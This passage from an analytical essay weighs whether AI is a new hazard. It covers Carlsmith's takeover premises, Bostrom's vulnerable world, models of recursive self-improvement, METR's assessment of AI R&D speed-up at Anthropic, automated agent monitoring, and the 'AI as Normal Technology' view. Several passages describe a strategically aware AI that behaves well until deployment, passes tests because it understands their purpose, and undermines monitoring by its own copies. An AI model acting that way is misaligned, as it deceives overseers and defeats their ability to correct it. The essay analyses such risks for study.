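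Carlsmith argues that numbers are better than phrases such as "significant risk", which hide disagreements, and that people who decide how much to spend on safety are assuming some probability whether they state it or not. That is a good reason to write estimates down premise by premise, as he did, because a reader can then see that Shah differs from him about remedies and Soares about dates. A bare "10%" is much less useful. It shows that a well-informed person is seriously worried, which matters when that person works on the technology, but it is weaker evidence of the risk than a measured accident rate would be.

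### How the view does on the three tests

The view has a good case on the pathway test. Earlier machines have harmed people by breaking or by doing what a bad operator wanted, but none has competently pursued a harmful objective that no human chose while working against the humans who tried to stop it. The pathway is old if it is described generally enough to include embezzlers, spies and rebels, who have always schemed against those in charge. But these people have human limits and needs, and no company produces them by accident and then copies them by the million. The pathway is new if AI systems come to have stable enough goals, and the assumption that they will is the weakest point in the theory.

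Whether the view passes the test of scale and speed depends on how severe the harm would be. Damage of $1 trillion, the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, would not be enough. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and the country's institutions survived. Permanent loss of human control would clearly pass, because institutions could no longer respond. The view therefore passes only if Carlsmith's fifth premise, that such a loss would occur, is true. In 2021 he thought this less likely than not, even if the first four premises were true.

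The strongest argument for this view is that existing defences could fail. Product testing, recalls and emergency shutdowns are designed for machines that do not respond to the people looking for faults. A strategically aware system could behave well until after deployment, and if companies used copies of the system to monitor it, the copies might have the same flaw. Some protections against dishonest people, such as audits and limits on access, would still help. As of 2026, this is a forecast about future systems. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

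## The view that AI is a new hazard because it speeds up invention

An AI system that had no goals of its own and obeyed people perfectly could still be dangerous if they used it for research, because the hazards would be the things it helped them discover. Science has produced nerve gas as well as vaccines, and people have usually had some years to adapt to one dangerous invention before the next arrived. AI that could do the work of human scientists, which is one of Karnofsky's routes to transformative AI, might eliminate that time.

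### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck, since people haven't been especially careful and can't un-invent a technology.

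Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but he imagines that anyone could have set off the same explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government could not keep the discovery secret for long, because physicists elsewhere would soon repeat it, and it could not easily ban materials found in every house. Some people would use the bomb out of hatred, for ransom or from curiosity, and Bostrom expects many cities would be destroyed even if the authorities responded harshly.

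The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing forbidden things. The world also has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well below Carlsmith's existential catastrophe.

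A world could be vulnerable in four ways:

- *Easy destruction.* Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, as with the easy bomb. The more harm one attack does, the less easy it has to be.
- *Incentives to attack.* A few powerful actors have reason to use a devastating weapon. For example, two nuclear states might each be safe only if they struck first.
- *Many small harms.* Millions of people each gain a little from an action that is ruinous in total, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% of annual income might tempt half the world.
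- *Hidden accidents.* A technology looks worth using and turns out to be catastrophic. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of the ingredients.

Bostrom regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis applies to technology in general. AI that does research would speed up invention, but it would not increase the number of catastrophic technologies that are possible to invent, so at first sight it would only bring forward dangers that people would have faced anyway.

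Timing matters because protection also takes time. A vulnerability opens when someone makes a dangerous discovery and closes when people can afford to prevent the damage. Bostrom therefore wants inventors to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. If all research speeds up, technologies may arrive in the same order but leave less time for laws and treaties.

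### Hazards awaiting control

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine a century of progress in a decade. They call the acceleration asymmetric because human decisions and institutions would not speed up as much as research. The atomic bomb is an example of why this could matter. About 80 months passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, which would be 8 months at ten times the pace. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. If physicists had worked ten times faster and diplomats at their usual speed, those 23 years would have included 230 years' worth of weapons research at the historical pace.

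Over the long run, the average number of unmanaged hazards equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time people need to deal with each. If researchers make one dangerous discovery every five years, and societies take four years to manage it, the average is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8. If discoveries come ten times as fast and the response still takes four years, the average is 2 × 4, or 8. Assuming that discoveries come at random, the slower world would be free of unmanaged hazards about 45% of the time, and the faster one about 0.03% of the time, or roughly three hours a year.

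These invented figures don't yet show that faster research is more dangerous overall. Suppose each unmanaged hazard has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. If twenty discoveries each create a hazard that stays unmanaged for four years, they produce 0.8 disasters on average, whether the discoveries arrive over a century or over ten years, though the faster pace concentrates the risk in a shorter period.

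The expected number of disasters rises if hazards compete for attention. Suppose governments can deal with only one hazard at a time. At the old pace of invention, they finish with each in four years and have a year to spare before the next. At the new pace, the backlog grows by nearly two hazards a year, the average hazard stays unmanaged for about 37 years, and the expected number of disasters goes from 0.8 to more than 7. The view therefore depends as much on a claim about institutions as on one about AI. It holds only if many hazards at once would overwhelm the people responsible for them, even though they could manage any one of them alone.

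*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists many challenges besides weapons, including AI takeover, technologies that help a small group hold power, the moral status of digital minds, and rules for the use of space. The same few governments could have to decide on some of these within the same few years.

### How AI research could feed on itself

The usual proposed cause of a tenfold acceleration is AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that writers use the term inconsistently. They ask instead when progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI capabilities improve faster and faster even if human labour,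 computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

Their model begins with algorithmic efficiency. If developers find a way to train an equally capable system with half the computing, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The return to research, r, measures how much efficiency people get for their effort when both grow steadily:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

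If effort grows by 10% a year and efficiency by 20%, r is 2. If efficiency grows by only 5%, r is 0.5. A low value means ideas are getting harder to find, so keeping up the same rate of progress takes much more effort.

The simplest case is one in which AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, so effort doubles too. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much extra effort it needs:

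1. To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, effort must grow at that rate divided by r.
2. In this simple case, effort grows exactly as fast as efficiency.
3. If r is 2, steady progress needs effort to grow only half as fast as efficiency. There is effort to spare, and progress accelerates.
4. If r is 0.5, steady progress needs effort to grow twice as fast as efficiency. There is too little effort, and progress fades.

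Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and that, at any given level of efficiency, twice the effort produces discoveries twice as fast. The next doublings would then take the following times.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

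In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. This can't happen, so something missing from the simple case, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow progress first.

In the general condition, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in capability, and by the percentage increase in capability from a 1% increase in efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The simple case uses r alone because it assumes that the other two factors multiply to 1.

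### Computing and experiments

That assumption is generous. AI researchers need to test their ideas, mostly by training models on expensive chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work.

If the number of experiments stays fixed, twice as many AI researchers will produce less than twice as much research. Suppose researchers account for 40% of effective effort and experiments for 60%, so that doubling the researchers alone multiplies effort by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Then r would have to exceed 2.5 for progress to accelerate. If every idea needs its own experiment and the experiments can't be made smaller, extra researchers add nothing. An attempt to measure how well research labour can replace experiments was inconclusive. AI with better judgement might need fewer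 experiments because it would choose them better.

Progress could also come in spurts. If training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total computing needed falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency does not quite double, and further gains depend almost entirely on the process that AI couldn't improve. There is also evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs, in which case better algorithms might have to wait for more chips.

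More capable AI brings in revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data to improve it further. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because factories and data centres take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Evidence from inside the companies

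Only a few companies do this kind of research at the frontier, and until late 2026 most of the evidence was their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results from the material behind it. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were close to the maximum score. Anthropic also compared Claude, its AI model, with human researchers who faced the same research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a version called Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, which would limit its usefulness as a researcher working alone even if it could reproduce any paper.

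In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, which means at least close collaboration, and none was at level 5.

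According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. This is a sensible way to handle so many records, but the models were grading work that other copies of Claude had done, so a shared blind spot could affect every rating.

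The share of tasks that Claude leads is also different from the gain in speed. If those tasks had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the whole process would be about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks could raise that figure, and new delays could lower it. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, the human engineers reviewing it became the slowest part of the process.

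OpenAI made a similar claim in an early-September post on automating research, which Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have a fuller AI researcher by March 2028. The intern does not decide what is worth studying, and OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements.

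Anthropic was more cautious about overall speed. A report it published in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible.

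### METR's investigation

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

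The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure is higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because METR included models Anthropic had not released. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

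The number is uncertain. Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic could be an exception, or its earlier scores could have understated its models' abilities.

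Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. If he is right about that, the secrecy is reasonable, but the public still has to take METR's word. The redaction is also a small example of Bostrom's problem with dangerous discoveries, because explaining a danger can help it spread.

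Staff estimates were far higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. People can also misjudge their own gain. A 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, when many people assumed the opposite.

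A twofold speed-up could also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method such as this can speed up progress without any feedback loop. METR itself thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

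### Whether the loop sustains itself

Progress can double in speed without the acceleration being self-sustaining. Anthropic's computing power was still growing during the period that METR studied, though its growth had not sped up. To tell whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, we would need to know what would happen to progress if that growth stopped.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, roughly estimated whether acceleration would sustain itself. Using one figure for algorithmic progress, they took efficiency to be tripling each year and assumed that research effort had also tripled, which makes r equal to 1. From the relation between computing and the Epoch index, they calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra index point made research at least 15% more productive. Claude had gained 16 points between February 2025 and the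 release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues thought was very likely too high. Even that gain works out at only about 9% a point, below the 15% needed.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The estimates they list for recent years range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, for the largest models or for the whole development process. The table below changes only this rate and keeps their other assumptions.

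| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | No |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

If the highest estimate is right, the loop might already sustain itself. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The companies have figures that would narrow the estimates, such as how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, but they publish very few of them.

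Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but the trend he extends is based on only about a year of data. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had no confidence in that conclusion.

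### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea of runaway improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step can hold back a process even if every other step gets faster. Large increases in computing power have also often produced fairly modest improvements in what computers can do.

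Economic history supports his view, since steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will quickly find the improvements it is good at finding and then run out of them.

But ideas getting harder to find does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because r already reflects this. When r is 1, researchers must double their effort for each doubling of efficiency, and in the simple model this is just enough to keep progress steady. Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who assume that a machine able to improve itself must do so at an increasing rate. The mathematician I. J. Good assumed this in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

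Even if Thorstad is right, a temporary acceleration could cause trouble. Two years of research at ten times the usual speed would bring 20 years' worth of discoveries, including four dangerous ones in the earlier example. Governments would have to deal with all four even if progress then returned to normal.

### Laboratories and factories

Faster AI research would not necessarily mean faster invention in other fields, where the delays Ben Jones described at the Stanford conference would remain. Suppose a project to develop a new material spends 60% of its time on reading, calculation and design, and 40% on laboratory work. If AI reduced the first part to nothing, the project would go 2.5 times as fast. For the project to go ten times as fast, laboratory work would have to take no more than a tenth of the project's original time.

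This limits the speed of each project but not the number of projects. If AI can run ten times as many at once, dangerous discoveries may occur ten times as often, even if each project takes as long as before. The number of laboratories then becomes the limit, and building more takes money and years. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots would also expand physical production, but this would come later than an acceleration that needs only software.

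Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could improve rapidly while the broad ones lag. They expect an early acceleration to favour work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics, over messier subjects. If so, the first unfamiliar hazards would probably come from software, and dangers that require a laboratory would arrive more slowly. The measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI do not show how much faster science in general has become.

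### Faster defences

AI could speed up protection too. In the earlier example, if the response became ten times faster along with the research, societies would need about five months to control each hazard, and the number of hazards awaiting control would return to 0.8. Disasters would be no more frequent than in the slower world, even though discoveries came ten times as fast, because each hazard would be unmanaged for a tenth of the time. This is a serious objection, and no one who claims that invention always outruns control can answer it.

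A partial speed-up is more likely. Suppose half of the four-year response is technical work that AI makes ten times faster, and the other half is negotiation and legislation that it can't speed up. Each response then takes 2.2 years, and an average of 4.4 hazards are awaiting control at any time. Each hazard is less dangerous than it would be with a four-year response, but governments have more than five times as many to handle at once as before.

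Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents gives some idea of how such a division of labour works. Mint reports that automated monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and roughly 50 of those transcripts reach a human. Automation sped up the defence, since no human team could have read a billion decisions, but the defence now depends on AI to choose the few cases people see. Anthropic gave only about 6% of its AI research computing to safety in one sample week in July. That figure understates the effort, because safety research often needs less computing than training a frontier model.

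Some dangers may have no affordable defence. Bostrom suggests that nuclear explosions could be one, and that if they had been easy to set off, better research might never have removed the vulnerability. He thinks the general remedies are extremely effective policing within states and strong governance among them, both of which carry serious dangers. In his version of such policing, everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously.

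MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not every problem can be left for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve later, because some challenges will arise before one exists and some opportunities to deal with them will close early. A treaty that limits who may own a technology, for example, is much easier to agree on before anybody depends on the technology. Early decisions also set precedents, and some preparations take years.

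### How this view does on the three tests

The view is weak on the pathway test. Research has always led to new hazards, and an AI system that helps a chemist find a poison contributes to the harm in the same way as a library or a talented colleague would. A particular discovery might open a pathway that nobody had seen before, but then the discovery would be the new hazard, and AI would be what the UN's disaster planners call a driver of risk.

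Scale and speed are a much better basis for the view. Institutions that can handle one new danger every few years might fail if they had to handle eight at once, even if each was of a familiar size. For this to happen, the acceleration would have to be large, reach well beyond AI research, and outpace any improvement in how institutions respond. METR's finding falls short of that because it concerns roughly a doubling at one company, on tasks that are easy to specify. A doubling across all of science would raise the number of hazards in the example from 0.8 to 1.6. The acceleration could meet these conditions within a few years, but as of November 2026 it does not.

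The result of the third test depends on what people discover. Secrecy and control over rare materials have helped to keep nuclear weapons in few hands. These measures would work just as well against a new weapon that needed a large factory, but would be useless against one that anyone could make from household goods. Faster research makes it more likely that people will face a weapon of this second kind before they have prepared for it, but nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible.

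## The view that AI enlarges familiar hazards and adds no new kind

Many people who study the dangers of AI expect it to worsen hazards that are older than computers, such as fraud, war, epidemics and sabotage, without adding new kinds. Some of them try to measure how much AI amplifies each hazard. Others make a broader claim about technology in general, that people will adopt AI slowly enough, and keep enough control over it, for ordinary institutions to cope.

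### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond the harm people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of general-purpose AI models that anyone can download. The method works for other AI too. An example of telephone fraud, with invented figures, shows how the steps fit together.

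1. *Name the threat.* A gang telephones older people, pretends to be a grandchild in trouble and asks for a bank transfer. Software now lets the gang copy the real grandchild's voice from a video online.
2. *Establish the existing risk.* Before voice cloning, the gang persuaded 200 people a year to send $2,000 each.
3. *Establish the existing defences.* Banks query unusual transfers and stop half of them, so 100 people a year lose a total of $200,000.
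4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* With cloned voices, the gang persuades 600 people. The banks still stop half the transfers, because their checks don't depend on why a customer believed the caller. Losses rise to $600,000, and AI's share of that is $400,000.
5. *Ask how easily people could defend against it.* A one-day hold on transfers to new accounts would stop 80% of the payments and bring losses down to $240,000. It would also delay honest customers, which is a cost.
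6. *State the uncertainties.* These figures assume that the gang makes as many calls as before. If AI made the calls too, the gang might persuade 6,000 people a year, and the banks might not have the staff to check so many transfers.

How much AI adds to fraud losses depends on the comparison. After the banks introduce the hold, losses are $40,000 above their old level. But the hold would also have cut losses from the old fraud to $80,000, so compared with a world that has the hold and no voice cloning, AI adds $160,000, four times as much.

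Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from tailored scam emails to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. The incomplete studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

They also worked through two cases themselves. For software that finds security flaws, they judged the added risk to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They made this judgement in February 2024, and models have become much better at finding flaws since then. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found that the added risk was already considerable. People had long faked such images with Photoshop, but anyone could now download a model already tuned to produce pictures of a particular person, and many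 such models could run on a phone or laptop.

So the method doesn't always give a reassuring answer. But it doesn't account for risks of which people have no prior understanding, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose not to consider AI takeover. An assessor who starts by naming a threat can measure how much a known hazard has grown but is unlikely to discover a new kind, so a finding of low marginal risk for seven familiar threats would be very little evidence about an eighth that nobody had thought to name.

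### AI in RAND's list of catastrophes

In 2022 the US Congress required an assessment of risks that could set back or end human civilisation within 30 years. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with five other hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
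|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear for past eruptions, weaker for global effects |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
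| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics will increase | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues consider AI fundamentally different from other hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to petrol on a fire because it makes other dangers worse, chiefly those that people create. This can happen when someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe or when AI fails in ways that are hard to detect and correct. In one of their examples, fake discount notices persuade households to use electricity at peak time, and the extra demand causes widespread blackouts. They think that whether such a disruption grows into a global catastrophe depends more on how fragile and connected the affected systems are than on any revolutionary ability of the AI.

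AI's lack of direct physical effect supports the amplifier view less than it seems to. A general also harms people only through soldiers and weapons, but a general with his own plans is a danger separate from the weapons. Whether AI is more like the petrol or the general depends on whether it comes to pursue its own goals, the question Carlsmith and Bostrom raised.

Willis and colleagues (2024) found no compelling evidence that AI could take over within the next 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises. In another RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) list loss of human control beside cyberattacks and biological weapons as catastrophic harms that have caused growing concern. Their list shows that the subject has become respectable at RAND, but it is not evidence that any of these harms will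 happen.

For each of the five hazards other than AI in the 2024 assessment, Willis and colleagues list ways to respond and recover, such as stockpiling food or developing medical treatments faster. For AI they call this "not applicable", because the routes to catastrophe are so uncertain. But if AI only made wars and epidemics worse, the plans for recovering from them ought to apply to AI too.

### AI as normal technology

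Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broader claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. Both are Princeton computer scientists who had worked on the marginal-risk paper. (The Narayanan at RAND is Anu Narayanan.)

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, so it doesn't mean minor. They see AI as a tool people can and should control, and they reject treating it as a separate species. Their claim is partly a description of present AI, partly a prediction and partly advice. In Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's terms, they expect AI to be at least transformative, but over decades.

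*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will take decades to change society, because a new ability has to pass through several stages first. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, and split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
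| Innovation, or building products | An AI code editor | Models can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and safety comes first |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

Law illustrates the gap between the first two rows. An AI model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different, and a tool that invents cases is of limited use to them. The stage in the last row can take the longest. For example, factory owners had to reorganise their work around electric motors before they gained much from them.

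The pace of adoption also limits how fast the technology improves, because systems often have to learn from use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took more than two decades because it would have been unsafe to speed up the learning by putting thousands of cars that drove badly on the roads.

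Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that harm comes from AI that people deploy, and that many steps separate a new ability from its deployment. They conclude that the speed of research matters less for safety than it first appears, because users, employers, courts and regulators can intervene at each step.

### Why power matters more than intelligence

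Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think the danger from an AI system depends much more on its power than on its intelligence. Suppose one hospital program knows more about medicines than any doctor but can only print advice, while a much cruder one controls the drug pumps. The cruder program could kill a patient even if no person made a mistake. People chose to connect it to the pumps and can disconnect it.

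"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that human power has come largely from tools and that AI is another tool people can use. They therefore doubt that it makes much sense to compare unaided humans with a superintelligence. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control.

Control doesn't require a person to approve every action. *AI as Normal Technology*, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, recommends auditing systems before and during use, and monitoring them so that people can step in when something looks wrong. It also recommends the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. For example, a travel-booking agent could have a card with a $1,000 limit and no access to its owner's email.

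### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think accidents and arms races must be studied one industry at a time. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, notes that they use aviation and self-driving cars to show how much safety can differ between industries. By an arms race they mean competitors deploying ever more powerful AI without enough oversight, so that careful companies lose to reckless ones. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which had no arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. People near a plant suffered from its accidents, and in many countries the public turned against the industry.

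This comparison works best where the victims know who harmed them, and less well if one company's AI harms strangers in another country. The essay also leaves out military AI, because so much of it is secret. Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project object that this excludes the central part of the problem, since the American armed forces now rely on civilian companies such as OpenAI and Google for their most advanced AI.

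On misuse, the essay argues that a model nobody can misuse is as unrealistic as a computer nobody can misuse. Writing a convincing email is a legitimate task, and a model often can't tell whether the email will go to a customer or a fraud victim. Spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, secure operating systems and trained staff are therefore better defences against email fraud than restrictions on the model.

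Narayanan and Kapoor give misalignment the least weight of the four risks. They argue that a system that badly misreads its instructions will fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability could be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Another such risk was the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast speculative risks with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

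The argument about early tests applies well to incompetent systems, but not to the strategically aware system Carlsmith describes, which would pass the minor tests because it understood their purpose.

### Resilience or restriction

If the danger depends on how people use AI, it makes sense to strengthen whatever AI might damage. Narayanan and Kapoor call this building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They prefer it to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands.

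The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, argues that nonproliferation would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has been hugely expensive, but it had some chance of success because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the basic techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a government would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheap could defeat these controls.

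Their best example is the history of the internet. Computer worms were a new class of attack that spread from machine to machine and caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, issuing fixes faster and paying outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited from them more than attackers because they have better access to their own systems.

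Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and they worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which are poorly defended now. For biological weapons, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Both measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

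Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in this reply that misuse risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational change. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a year to approve new security software. The slow economic change that Narayanan and Kapoor predict therefore doesn't protect against misuse, and the lag even increases the risk because it delays only the defenders.

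Resilience also depends on governments acting in time, and Narayanan and Kapoor say American policy on it has been underwhelming. Building resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies. They think restrictions on a few companies appeal largely because they are easier to impose.

### How far AI has spread

The two sides read the evidence on adoption very differently, largely because they count different things. A study that Narayanan cites found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which amounts to assuming that people got about 25% more done while using AI. Even the upper figure is only about half a year's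 growth at the recent American average of 1.6%.

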